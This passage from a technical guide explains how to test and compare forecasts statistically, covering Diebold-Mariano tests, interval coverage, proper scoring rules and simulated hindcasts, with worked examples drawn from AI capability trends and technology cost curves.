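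Professional forecasters have often reacted too slowly to news. Nordhaus found that successive revisions to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 adjustments to forecasts between 1978 and 1982 and concluded that forecasters took in news gradually, as if they disliked large and sudden changes. The Federal Reserve's staff sometimes overreacted instead. *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?* (Messina, Sinclair and Stekler, 2014) analysed the staff's forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation from 1975 to 2008 and found no significant positive coefficients and several significant negative ones, so smaller revisions would have been more accurate in those cases.

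A significant coefficient does not always mean that someone made a mistake. A forecaster who does not know the drift has good reason to revise their estimate of it after each surprise, and some overreaction may be unavoidable when the record is short. The average of many forecasts can also be slow to respond to news when no individual forecaster is. If half of a panel updates fully each quarter, news that justifies raising the forecast by one doubling moves the average by 0.5 doublings in the first quarter, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third. Testers should therefore track individual forecasters where possible.

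Revisions that follow from the same model release are not independent, so changing the figures for 2027, 2028 and 2030 on one day counts as roughly one observation. But a forecaster who updates every quarter makes four separate revisions a year at any lead time, while year-ahead forecasts give only one non-overlapping error a year.

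## Comparing forecasts and checking their intervals

To choose between two forecasters, a tester has to score both on the same outcomes and check whether the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce. A test for bias is not enough, because a biased forecaster can still be the best one available.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, turned this comparison into a test of one average. The tester chooses a loss, which is a measure of how bad an error is, usually its square or its absolute size. The loss difference for the forecasts made in period $t$ is

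$$d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t}),$$

where $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ are the two forecasters' errors. It is positive when the first forecaster did worse. If both are equally accurate, its mean is zero, and the test statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\Lambda/n}},$$

where $\hat\Lambda$ is the estimated long-run variance of the loss differences. Diebold and Mariano added up the autocovariances to lag $h-1$, as Hansen and Hodrick did, and used the normal cut-off of 1.96. The two forecasters' errors may be biased, skewed or correlated with each other, because the test uses only the loss difference.

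Suppose two forecasters each make twelve forecasts, four quarters ahead, and their squared errors differ by 0.8, 1.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0, −0.3, −0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean difference is 0.4. The autocovariances at lags 0 to 3 are 0.157, 0.113, 0.023 and −0.058, so the long-run variance is 0.31, the standard error is 0.16 and the statistic is 2.49, which rejects equal accuracy. But the correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), given earlier, multiplies the statistic by $\sqrt{0.5}=0.71$ when $n=12$ and $h=4$, and takes the cut-off from the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The corrected statistic is 1.76 and the cut-off is 2.20, so the test no longer rejects. With this $n$ and $h$, the original statistic would have to exceed 3.11 to reject equal accuracy.

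| Method | Statistic | 5% cut-off | Rejects equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test that ignores the overlap | 3.35 | 2.20 | Yes |
| Diebold-Mariano | 2.49 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Diebold-Mariano, corrected | 1.76 | 2.20 | No |
| Periodogram | 2.08 | 2.78 | No |

The last row uses a fixed-smoothing method that Coroneo and Iacone (2020) recommended for short records. It estimates the long-run variance from how strongly the loss differences follow the $m$ slowest waves that complete whole cycles within the record. $m$ is usually the cube root of $n$, rounded down (here 2), and the cut-off comes from the t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom.

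The corrected test still cannot be computed when the estimated long-run variance is negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that for forecasts six periods ahead, negative estimates occurred about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with 8. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which means automatically rejecting the null hypothesis. In the worst simulated cases, that rule rejected a true null hypothesis almost half the time at a nominal level of 10%. When negative estimates were instead treated as failures to reject, the false rejection rate reached about 16%. The periodogram test's rate stayed close to 10% in most settings.

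Coroneo and Iacone's results for US professional forecasters show that these choices can change a test's conclusion on real data. Shin and Schor reproduced all 258 test statistics from that study. In the 40-quarter comparison with a no-change forecast described earlier, the Diebold-Mariano statistic is 2.79, or 2.76 after the correction, and both reject equal accuracy at the 5% level, but none of the fixed-smoothing versions does. Over all 120 quarters from 1987, the statistic is about 5 with either approach, so the professionals' advantage was probably real but 40 quarters were too few to establish it.

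Small advantages take far more forecasts to detect. Shin and Schor also simulated pairs of one-step forecasts in which one method's mean squared error was about 3% lower than the other's. They adjusted every test to give false alarms 5% of the time. The best test then detected the difference 13% of the time with 75 forecasts and 81% of the time with 1,000.

### When the loss difference is stationary

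The series being forecast can trend, but the loss difference must have a constant mean and variance, and its autocorrelation must fade as forecasts get further apart in time.

Errors in raw units break this requirement. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, forecaster A always misses by the same percentage, and forecaster B is always right. In squared FLOP, A's loss grows 25-fold a year, so the last of four yearly forecasts accounts for 96% of the total. The t-statistic is only 1.06, even though B was more accurate every year. Faster growth would push it towards 1, the value it takes when a single observation dominates. If errors are measured in logs instead, A's loss is the same every year.

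Taking logs is not enough if the lead time varies. Suppose someone published a trend line in 2022, and a tester compares it every year with a one-year forecast that starts from the latest value. If shocks are permanent, the trend line's expected squared error grows by at least $K^2$ a year, while the one-year forecast's stays the same. The tester should compare forecasts with the same lead time.

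An expanding window uses all the data available at each forecast date, so its growth estimates improve over time. By the earlier formula $K^2(h+h^2/m)$, the expected squared error four periods ahead is $8K^2$ with four past changes and $4.8K^2$ with twenty. The loss difference against a rival that uses a preset growth rate therefore shrinks as the record gets longer. A rolling window avoids this by always using the latest $m$ changes.

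If the mean of the loss difference changes over time, the estimated long-run variance is too large, as it was for bias tests when progress sped up. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, proved that the standard test then almost never rejects a true null hypothesis in long records, and can miss real differences. They subtract a local average of the loss differences, instead of the overall mean, before estimating the variance. Their null hypothesis is also weaker, because it requires the two forecasters to be equally accurate only on average, so each can be better at different times.

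Forecast errors on benchmarks are hard to compare when scores are near the ceiling. A forecast that is too low by 0.5 on the logit scale misses by 12 percentage points if it was 50%, but by 0.4 points if it was 99%. Squared errors in points therefore shrink towards zero as scores approach 100%, whoever is forecasting. Measuring errors in logits avoids this but magnifies sampling noise near the ceiling. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error of the logit is about 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.45 at 99%. Testers should decide in advance the forecast score above which they will exclude a benchmark.

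For forecasts in logs with a fixed lead time and a rolling window of $m$ periods, the loss difference for a random walk with drift is stationary if the size of the shocks is constant. But it is correlated up to lag $h+m-1$, because forecasts made $m$ periods apart can share shocks through their growth estimates. Diebold and Mariano's formula includes correlations only up to lag $h-1$. With 75 forecasts, Shin and Schor's simulations of this longer dependence gave nearly the same false rejection rates as in the earlier table.

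### The baselines to beat

Forecasters should compare their methods with the simplest alternatives. A "no change" forecast repeats the latest value, and is the best forecast for a random walk without drift. A "same slope as before" forecast is the one described earlier for a random walk with drift. Neither needs a theory of AI progress, so a more elaborate method that cannot beat them has not been shown to be useful for forecasting.

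A no-change forecast is surprisingly hard to beat in economics. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, compared eight ways to predict US inflation, including four machine-learning methods, with just over 200 forecasts at each lead time. The no-change forecast matched or beat the other seven at short and medium lead times. Simple methods have an advantage when data are scarce because they have little to estimate. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a wide review of the field, describe simple methods as robust and less prone to overfitting, which means mistaking noise for a pattern.

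A no-change forecast is far too easy a baseline for training compute. If a series grows by two doublings a year, with yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.41 doublings, the expected squared error a year ahead is 4.17 for no change and 0.19 for a trend forecast whose slope is estimated from eight yearly changes. A forecaster with a mean squared error of 1 would have about a quarter of the no-change error but five times the trend error, so reporting only the win over no change would be misleading. No change is a strong baseline for saturated benchmarks, or for a single model whose abilities are fixed.

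The baseline "same slope as before" also doesn't specify how far back to measure the slope. METR's doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024 give very different forecasts, so a tester who picks the weakest as the baseline can make almost any rival look good. The tester should choose the period before seeing the outcomes.

### When one model contains the other

Comparisons with simple baselines often involve nested models, where setting the larger model's coefficients to particular values gives the smaller one. For example, a model that uses a published growth rate is a special case of one that re-estimates growth from recent data.

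Suppose the published rate is exactly right. The re-estimated forecast is still worse, because it adds the noise in its own estimate. With eight past changes, its expected squared error one year ahead is 12.5% higher. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, showed that this handicap is general when the smaller model is "no change" and the series really is unpredictable. A plain Diebold-Mariano test will therefore tend to favour the published rate when the tester wants to know whether that rate is correct. The adjustment adds back the squared gap between the two forecasts, $f_1$ from the smaller model and $f_2$ from the larger:

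$$d_t^{adj} = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2 + (f_{1,t}-f_{2,t})^2 = 2\,e_{1,t}\,(f_{2,t}-f_{1,t}).$$

The right-hand side shows why it works. If the smaller model is correct, its errors can't be predicted from anything known at the forecast date, including the gap between the two forecasts, so the adjusted difference averages zero. If the larger model captures a real predictive relationship, its forecasts tend to differ from the smaller model's in the same direction as the smaller model's errors, and the average is positive.

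A false model can forecast as well as the true one, or better. Clark and McCracken (2009) studied the case where the larger model's extra coefficients are not zero but are so small that the two models forecast equally well, and built simulated critical values for it. As with bias corrections, re-estimating growth from eight past changes improves forecasts only if the published rate is wrong by more than $0.41/\sqrt 8 = 0.145$ doublings a year. A published rate that is off by 0.1 therefore gives better forecasts than the re-estimated rate, even though a long enough record would show that it is wrong.

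The Diebold-Mariano statistic is also no longer normally distributed when the models are nested, the smaller one is correct and the estimation window expands. The two forecasts then converge, so the loss difference and its variance both approach zero. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024) avoid this problem in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* by adding a small random disturbance to the statistic's numerator and denominator, so testers need not know beforehand whether the models coincide.

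*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) instead compares forecasting methods as people use them, including their estimation noise. It keeps the estimation window at a fixed length, so the forecasts never converge and nested models need no special treatment. Its conditional test checks whether anything known at the forecast date predicts which method will do better. The tester regresses the loss difference on a constant and the known variables, then tests whether all the coefficients are zero. For example, a random walk and a fitted trend line may be equally accurate on average, yet the random walk might do better whenever the latest AI system is far above the trend line, and the fitted line might do better otherwise. A forecaster who knew that could switch between them. For forecasts $h$ periods ahead, the most recent loss difference available as a predictor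 is $h$ periods older than the one being predicted. In short records, each extra variable also uses up scarce data.

### Two comparisons of AI forecasts

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to predict a model's benchmark scores, using 38 language models released over about 18 months. The predictors were release date, the logarithm of training compute, the Elo rating (a score based on which model's answers users preferred) and the first principal component, a single number that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups and tested each predictor on the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. The typical error over six benchmarks was 0.068 for the principal component, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

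Pimpale and colleagues ran no significance test. Their setup yields about 170 errors per predictor, but only three test periods. Averaging within each period leaves three loss differences and a t-test cut-off of 4.30. The difference between the principal component and release date averages 0.078, so a t-test would reject only if the three differences had a standard deviation below 0.031. Differences of 0.047, 0.078 and 0.109 would just be enough. The difference between the principal component and Elo averages 0.012, so the standard deviation would have to be below 0.005. A sign test could not reject, because even three wins out of three give a p-value of 0.25.

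Using the six benchmarks as the sample gives p = 0.031 for six wins out of six, but this assumes the benchmarks are independent, and Pimpale and colleagues cite evidence that a single component explains about 80% of the variation in scores. The growing estimation window and raw percentage scores also fit the test's assumptions poorly, as does the difference in scale between benchmarks. MuSR scores range only from 0.33 to 0.51 across the models, so any sensible method will have small errors on it, while IFEval scores range from 0.24 to 0.87 and influence the average much more.

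The 0.068 error also applies only to models that already exist, because a new model's principal component comes from its scores on other benchmarks. To forecast in advance, Pimpale and colleagues first predicted the component from the release date and then the score from the component, and they tested these forecasts only on frontier models. Their error was 0.082, against 0.095 when they went through Elo and 0.125 when they predicted scores directly from the date. They dropped any test period without a frontier model, so some comparisons may rest on two periods, for which the cut-off is 12.7. The data make it plausible that an intermediate measure of ability helps, but do not show which measure is better, and some test periods were only two months long.

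*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) uses far more data to study a different problem, in which the AI models stay fixed and the questions change. Thomas, Block and Goldblum scored 19 open models on 12 datasets sorted by date, such as patents by year of grant. They then used each model's earlier scores to predict its score on the next year's or month's material. The table shows the average size of the error in percentage points. Persistence is their name for the no-change forecast, and Chronos-2 is a neural network trained to forecast time series.

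| Method | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

The yearly figures cover up to 114 combinations of dataset and year, or 2,166 errors per method. The 19 models are far from independent, because a year of unusually hard questions lowers all their scores together. When Thomas and colleagues removed the part of the error common to all models, persistence's monthly advantage over the average of past scores fell from 20% to 3%. The datasets also overlap. Three come from the same medical database and two from the same list of software vulnerabilities, which leaves nine separate sources.

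A cautious test would average the loss differences within each of the nine sources and use the t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, whose cut-off is 2.31. Persistence, which repeats the last score, beats the average of past scores by 1.08 points a year ahead. That is significant if the nine sources' gaps have a standard deviation below 1.4 points, which is plausible given typical errors of two to three points. Chronos-2, a neural network, beats persistence by 0.06 points, which would be significant only if the standard deviation were below 0.08. The yearly results therefore support using recent scores, but they do not support choosing a neural network over persistence.

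Thomas and colleagues also tested 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems sorted by month. Persistence had the smallest error, 8.51 points against 8.54 for a linear trend and 8.84 for Chronos-2. At most twelve months had the required year of history, so these small differences don't show which method is better. The average of past scores did much worse, at 15.5 points, and leaving out any one month changed persistence's advantage only slightly.

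The best method also depends on what the forecast is for. At monthly intervals, persistence predicted scores more accurately than the average of past scores did, but it was worse at picking the best model for the next month. Errors common to all models affect their predicted scores but not their ranking. Someone choosing a model should use a loss that measures how much less accurate the chosen model was than the best one.

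### Coverage

A tester can check a forecaster's intervals by counting misses, the outcomes that fall outside them. If 90% intervals are right, each has a 10% chance of a miss, and if the outcomes are also independent, the number of misses among $n$ intervals has a binomial distribution. Four or more misses out of twelve would then have a probability of 2.6%, so that many misses would be good evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

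Detecting bad intervals takes many outcomes. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a tester needs 25 independent intervals and rejects the forecaster's claim if six or more miss. Intervals that are too wide are even harder to detect. Even if every outcome falls inside its interval, the tester needs 29 outcomes before the chance of such a run from correct 90% intervals drops below 5%.

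When forecasts overlap, their misses cluster. Suppose a forecaster knows the drift and volatility of a random walk and, every period, gives a correct 90% interval for four periods ahead. Neighbouring errors then have a correlation of 0.75, as before. After one miss, the next interval misses with a probability of 44% instead of 10%. The probability falls to about 25% for the interval after that, then 14%, and returns to 10% once the forecasts share no shocks. Over twelve forecasts, this clustering doubles the variance of the number of misses, and four or more misses occur roughly 8% of the time instead of 2.6%. Testers who use the binomial distribution will therefore judge good forecasters overconfident about three times as often as they should.

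Keeping only non-overlapping intervals restores the binomial distribution for the number of misses, but very few intervals may remain. With three intervals, two misses are enough to reject 90% coverage, but a forecaster whose 90% intervals contain 70% of outcomes would miss twice or more only 22% of the time.

Coverage also depends on which uncertainty the interval includes. Pimpale and colleagues forecast when AI would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Their central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They computed the interval by refitting their curves to 10,000 resampled versions of the data. Resampling measures uncertainty in the fitted curve, but it treats the AI models as independent points around that curve and so leaves out permanent shocks. Even this wide interval may therefore be too narrow, and a single outcome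 will provide little evidence about whether it is.

### Scoring a whole forecast

A forecaster can achieve perfect coverage with useless 90% intervals by making nine out of ten extremely wide and the tenth extremely narrow. Good forecasts also need to be sharp, meaning that they concentrate probability on a small range. A proper scoring rule rewards both coverage and sharpness. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, define it as a penalty that forecasters minimise on average by stating the distribution they believe.

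The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is one of the most widely used. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual outcome,

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\right)^2 dz,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Each value of $z$ poses a yes-or-no question, whether the outcome will be at most $z$, and the score adds up the squared errors of the forecast's answers. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, with $w=(y-\mu)/\sigma$,

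$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[w\,(2\Phi(w)-1)+2\varphi(w)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right],$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution and density. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. If a forecaster publishes only a 95% interval, the tester can use the interval score, which is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it. (The 40 is 2 divided by the 5% chance of a miss.)

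The two forecasts for year 11 in the earlier example show how the scores differ. The fixed trend gave 21.9 with a standard error of 0.32, and the random walk gave 22.0 with a standard error of 0.84. The first two scores in the table are calculated using a normal distribution for each forecast. Lower scores are better.

| Score | Outcome 21.9, fixed trend | Outcome 21.9, random walk | Outcome 20.9, fixed trend | Outcome 20.9, random walk |
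|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Logarithmic | −0.22 | 0.75 | 4.66 | 1.60 |
| Interval, 95% | 1.5 | 4.0 | 13.5 | 4.0 |

If each outcome happened once, both models would have an average CRPS of 0.45. But the random walk would have the better logarithmic score, 1.18 against 2.22, because that score penalizes confident misses much more heavily than CRPS does. The tester therefore has to choose the score before seeing the outcomes, and can then run a Diebold-Mariano test on the differences between two forecasters' scores, with the same allowance for overlap as for other loss differences.

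No score is reliable if the tester chooses which outcomes to count after seeing them. Lerch and colleagues simulated a forecaster with the best possible information and an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to the same forecast. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. When they counted only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. People who look back at a sudden jump in AI capabilities and ask who predicted it are selecting in the same way, which favours whoever always forecasts fast progress. Testers can safely select by forecast instead, for example by scoring every occasion on which someone predicted a jump.

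## Testing forecasts on past data with simulated errors

A hindcast is a forecast made after the fact using only the data available at an earlier date, then compared with what followed. It is a harder test than checking how well a curve fits past data, because a curve can fit closely and still forecast badly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules for predicting the costs of 62 technologies. One rule fitted past data well, but they left it out of the final comparison because its forecast errors were large and inconsistent.

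Hindcasts from a short series overlap, and each depends on a slope estimated from a few past changes. The corrections in earlier sections mostly handle one of these problems at a time, and many need a long record. Simulation handles both together. The tester generates thousands of artificial series from a hypothesised model, such as a random walk with drift, then runs the same hindcasts and computes the same statistic on each one. The results form the simulated null distribution, which shows how large the statistic gets by chance when the model is true. The errors don't have to be independent, because the artificial errors overlap in the same way as the real ones.

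### Six hindcasts from nine values

The nine invented yearly values used earlier (0, 2.4, 3.9, 6.3, 7.9, 10.4, 12.1, 13.8 and 16.0 doublings) allow six hindcasts if each slope comes from the latest five changes.

| Forecast date | Slope | Error, 1 year ahead | Error, 2 years ahead | Error, 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 2.08 | −0.38 | −0.76 | −0.64 |
| Year 6 | 1.94 | −0.24 | +0.02 | |
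| Year 7 | 1.98 | +0.22 | | |

The forecasts show no evidence of bias. Their average error is −0.30, which means they were too high on average, by almost two naive standard errors of 0.15. But in artificial random walks with yearly shocks of 0.41 doublings, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.46, three times the naive figure. When average errors are measured relative to each series' own volatility, 56% of the artificial series have one at least this far from zero.

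The size of the errors can be tested in the same way. The mean squared error of the six hindcasts is 0.21. Artificial random walks give 0.40 on average, and artificial fixed trends with deviations of 0.233 give 0.16. The observed value is closer to the fixed trend's, but the mean squared error of the random walks has a standard deviation of 0.41, about as large as its average. The average of six overlapping squared errors varies about as much as the average of two independent ones. Even the best test can therefore rarely reject either model from a single short series.

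### Pooling 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond got around this by pooling many short series. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs fell significantly in a one-sided t-test on the yearly changes at the 10% level. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 values.

For each technology, they went to every possible past year, estimated the slope from the latest five changes, and forecast the cost in every later year of the series. A series of $T$ years gives

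$$\frac{(T-5)(T-6)}{2}$$

forecasts, which is 45 for a 15-year series. Altogether there were 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for up to 20 years ahead, and Farmer and Lafond used those.

These 6,391 errors come from only about 1,000 yearly values. The 79-year milk series supplies a fifth of them, and the six longest series supply more than half. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively.

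The errors were scaled as described earlier so that they could be combined. With five past changes, the scaled errors should follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

Farmer and Lafond gave several reasons for testing this with simulations rather than formulas. Their formula for correlated shocks is inaccurate with only five past changes, partly because it treats the estimated volatility as independent of the forecast error. When neighbouring changes are similar, a few of them also vary less than the whole series. With the autocorrelation Farmer and Lafond eventually chose, five changes understate the variance by 18% on average. The forecasts also overlap, both in the years they predict and in the years used to estimate their slopes. Even an exact formula gives only the expected result, and 53 short series will differ from it by chance.

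Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, isolated the effect of overlapping forecast errors. They simulated 200 technologies for 50 years each, which gave 198,000 overlapping errors. The scaled errors departed slightly from the predicted distribution, even when they used the true volatility. This departure disappeared when they simulated 198,000 separate seven-year series and took one error from each.

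In Farmer and Lafond's simulations, each artificial dataset contains 53 series with the same lengths as the real ones. Each series has the growth rate and volatility that they estimated from the corresponding technology's full record. They reran every hindcast on the artificial data, computed the statistic, and repeated this with new random shocks, 10,000 times for the test of the error distribution.

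### What the simulations rejected

Farmer and Lafond compared three values of $\theta$, the share of each shock that recurs a year later. They used three measures of how far the distribution of the scaled errors was from the predicted t distribution, so the table gives ranges of p-values.

| $\theta$ | Where it comes from | Simulated squared errors compared with real ones | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
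| 0 | Assumes uncorrelated shocks | About half as large | Lower still than for 0.25 |
| 0.25 | Average of the technologies' own estimates | Too small up to 6 years ahead | 0.001 to 0.011 |
| 0.63 | Chosen to match the errors | Similar at all 20 lead times | 0.16 to 0.21 |

Uncorrelated shocks are clearly incompatible with the data. A random walk with $\theta=0.63$ has a correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring changes. At long lead times, this multiplies the variance of the forecast errors by

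$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2},$$

which is 1.9 for $\theta=0.63$. Intervals that ignore the correlation are then too narrow by more than a quarter.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, even at the 10% level. Beyond that, progress tended to be slower than forecast. But only 20 of the 53 technologies have any forecasts 12 years ahead. Only nine have any 20 years ahead, and milk accounts for 54 of those 121 forecasts.

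Fat-tailed shocks, which produce extreme values more often, could not replace autocorrelation as the explanation for the large errors because they mostly increased errors at short lead times. Frequent changes in growth rates, another possible explanation, would have made old data misleading and reduced the benefit of estimating the slope from more data. Instead, using 8, 12 or 16 changes rather than 4 reduced the errors by roughly as much as theory predicts when growth rates are constant.

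### The cost of choosing a parameter to match the errors

Farmer and Lafond found $\theta=0.63$ by simulating 3,000 datasets for each candidate value and choosing the value whose squared errors were closest to the real ones, averaged over the 20 lead times. The table shows a good match partly because $\theta$ was chosen to produce one. The match is still somewhat informative, because a single number had to fit 20 lead times, and no value of $\theta$ below 1 was guaranteed to produce errors as large as the real ones.

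The p-values of 0.16 to 0.21 are probably too high, because Farmer and Lafond chose $\theta = 0.63$ to suit the real data and then used the same value for the artificial data. It would be fairer to choose $\theta$ again for each artificial dataset, which would make the artificial data fit better and the real data look worse by comparison. Another option is to choose $\theta$ using half of the technologies and test it on the other half.

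The more than 6,000 forecasts Farmer and Lafond use contain much less information than their number suggests, which weakens their argument that one parameter estimated from so many forecasts should be reasonably reliable. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 probably arises because something besides year-to-year momentum, such as occasional changes in trend, makes the errors larger, and the higher $\theta$ absorbs its effect.

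Lafond and colleagues instead used $\theta = 0.19$, the average of the technologies' own estimates. Matching the errors suggested a value of about 0.4 in their data, but the result changed with the length of the estimation window and the longest lead time, which they took as a sign that the model was not quite right. The real errors were still compatible with the ranges simulated using 0.19. At long lead times, 0.19 widens an interval by 17% compared with uncorrelated shocks, and 0.63 widens it by 38%. Someone who borrows a value of $\theta$ for AI should show the results for both values.

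### Fixed trends, random walks and experience curves

Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk with drift forecasts better on average than a fixed trend, especially at short lead times. A forecast by Nagy and colleagues shows why. The cost of solar power had risen above its long-term trend by 2009, so, using a fixed trend, they forecast a sudden drop back to the line the following year. They preferred fixed trends partly because the errors were more stable.

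Farmer and Lafond found that allowing for autocorrelation when making the forecast reduced the squared error by only a few percent, even one year ahead. Autocorrelation matters much more for the width of the forecast intervals.

Lafond and colleagues applied the same method to experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles (Wright's law). They compared these curves on 51 technologies with a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The experience curves were only slightly more accurate, even though they used actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

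Cumulative production grows very smoothly. If production grows by about 10% a year with random shocks of 10%, yearly growth in cumulative production varies by only about 2 percentage points. When cumulative production grows at a constant rate, Moore's law and Wright's law make identical forecasts.

The same problem affects attempts to forecast AI capabilities from training compute instead of the date. As long as compute grows steadily, past data cannot show which is the better predictor. There are also few data points for the comparison. Of the 62 AI systems recorded by Costa (2026) in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

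### A procedure for AI series

Some checks of AI trends use a single forecast date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a trend to the time horizons of frontier models released before the "coding-agent break" and compares that trend with later models. All the errors in this kind of check depend on the same estimated slope. The paper's uncertainty bands come from resampling the models, so they leave out permanent shocks, as did the RE-Bench interval of Pimpale and colleagues. The following procedure uses every possible forecast date and can include those shocks.

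1. **Freeze the data.** Use the values that were public at each forecast date, if they still exist. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A hindcast from corrected values uses information that nobody had at the time.

2. **Fix the rules in advance.** Choose the forecasting method, the lead times, the statistic and the length of the estimation window before computing any errors. Because companies release models at irregular intervals, define the window in years, not in number of models.

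3. **Make every hindcast.** At each release date with a full window behind it, estimate the slope and forecast every later value. Use the earlier formulas for irregular release dates to estimate the slope and scale the errors. The average scaled error tests for bias, and the average squared one tests whether the intervals are wide enough.

4. **Choose the model to test.** For a random walk with drift, estimate the growth rate and the volatility $K$ from the full record. Add autocorrelation if growth may have momentum, but don't try to estimate it from a dozen points.

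5. **Generate an artificial history of all models.** Draw a random path for the underlying frontier and place artificial models on the real release dates, with a random shortfall for each one. Include dates of models that set no record. Then add measurement noise, which the next section discusses.

6. **Apply the same filters.** Keep only the artificial models that beat all earlier ones, and drop whatever the real dataset drops, such as time horizons above 16 hours. Adjust the growth rate and volatility from step 4 until the artificial records have, on average, the same growth and volatility as the real ones.

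7. **Repeat the hindcasts on the artificial series.** Use the same code as in step 3, and estimate every slope and volatility again. If the real errors influenced the choice of any parameter, choose it again for each artificial series.

8. **Run steps 5 to 7 about 10,000 times.** If $r$ of $N$ artificial statistics are at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is $(r+1)/(N+1)$. With 1,000 runs, a true p-value of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and with 10,000 runs it has one of 0.2.

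9. **Test other models and measure the power.** Repeat the procedure with a fixed trend and with a range of values for the volatility and autocorrelation. Then generate series whose growth rate really does change, and count how often the test detects it.

Steps 5 and 6 matter because a frontier series cannot fall. A random walk that grows by two doublings a year, with a yearly standard deviation of 0.41 doublings, falls in about 8% of months. Comparing that walk directly with a series of records therefore tests the wrong model. Using the real release dates is a simplification, because companies may hold a model back until it beats its rivals.

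The result will often be inconclusive. For example, METR's trend on its newer task suite is based on 11 record-setting models. If each slope is estimated from five changes, these models allow only 15 hindcasts, which overlap heavily.

Pooling AI series helps less than pooling technologies did for Farmer and Lafond, because one release can move several AI series at once. The simulated series must therefore share some of their shocks. Some of Farmer and Lafond's data may also have shared shocks. They classed 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, and much of that data came from a single book published in 1972. If a change in energy prices affected many of those costs at once, simulating separate shocks for each technology would make the null distribution too narrow.

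Their data also suggest that the shocks in AI series could be large. Technologies that improved faster were more volatile, and a straight line relating the two had an R² of 0.87. Extended to fivefold growth a year, that line implies yearly shocks of 1.8 doublings, and a version fitted in logs implies 1.0, compared with 0.41 in the examples here. The extrapolation is rough because it goes to nearly twice the growth rate of the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing. But with yearly shocks of 1.0 doublings, detecting a given error in a growth rate would take about six times as many years as with 0.41.

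### Models that nobody simulated

A simulated null distribution can show that the data are incompatible with a model, but not that the model is true. Several models may pass the test and still make very different forecasts. The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits three curves to the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The straight line reaches one month in September 2028, the power law in January 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027. For a time horizon of 125 years, the dates range from December 2029 to July 2032. If hindcasts do not reject any of the three, the forecaster has to choose between them on other grounds or report all of them.

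The simulations also include only the kinds of surprise that the tester built in. If the simulated drift is constant, the p-value doesn't account for the chance that the trend will end.

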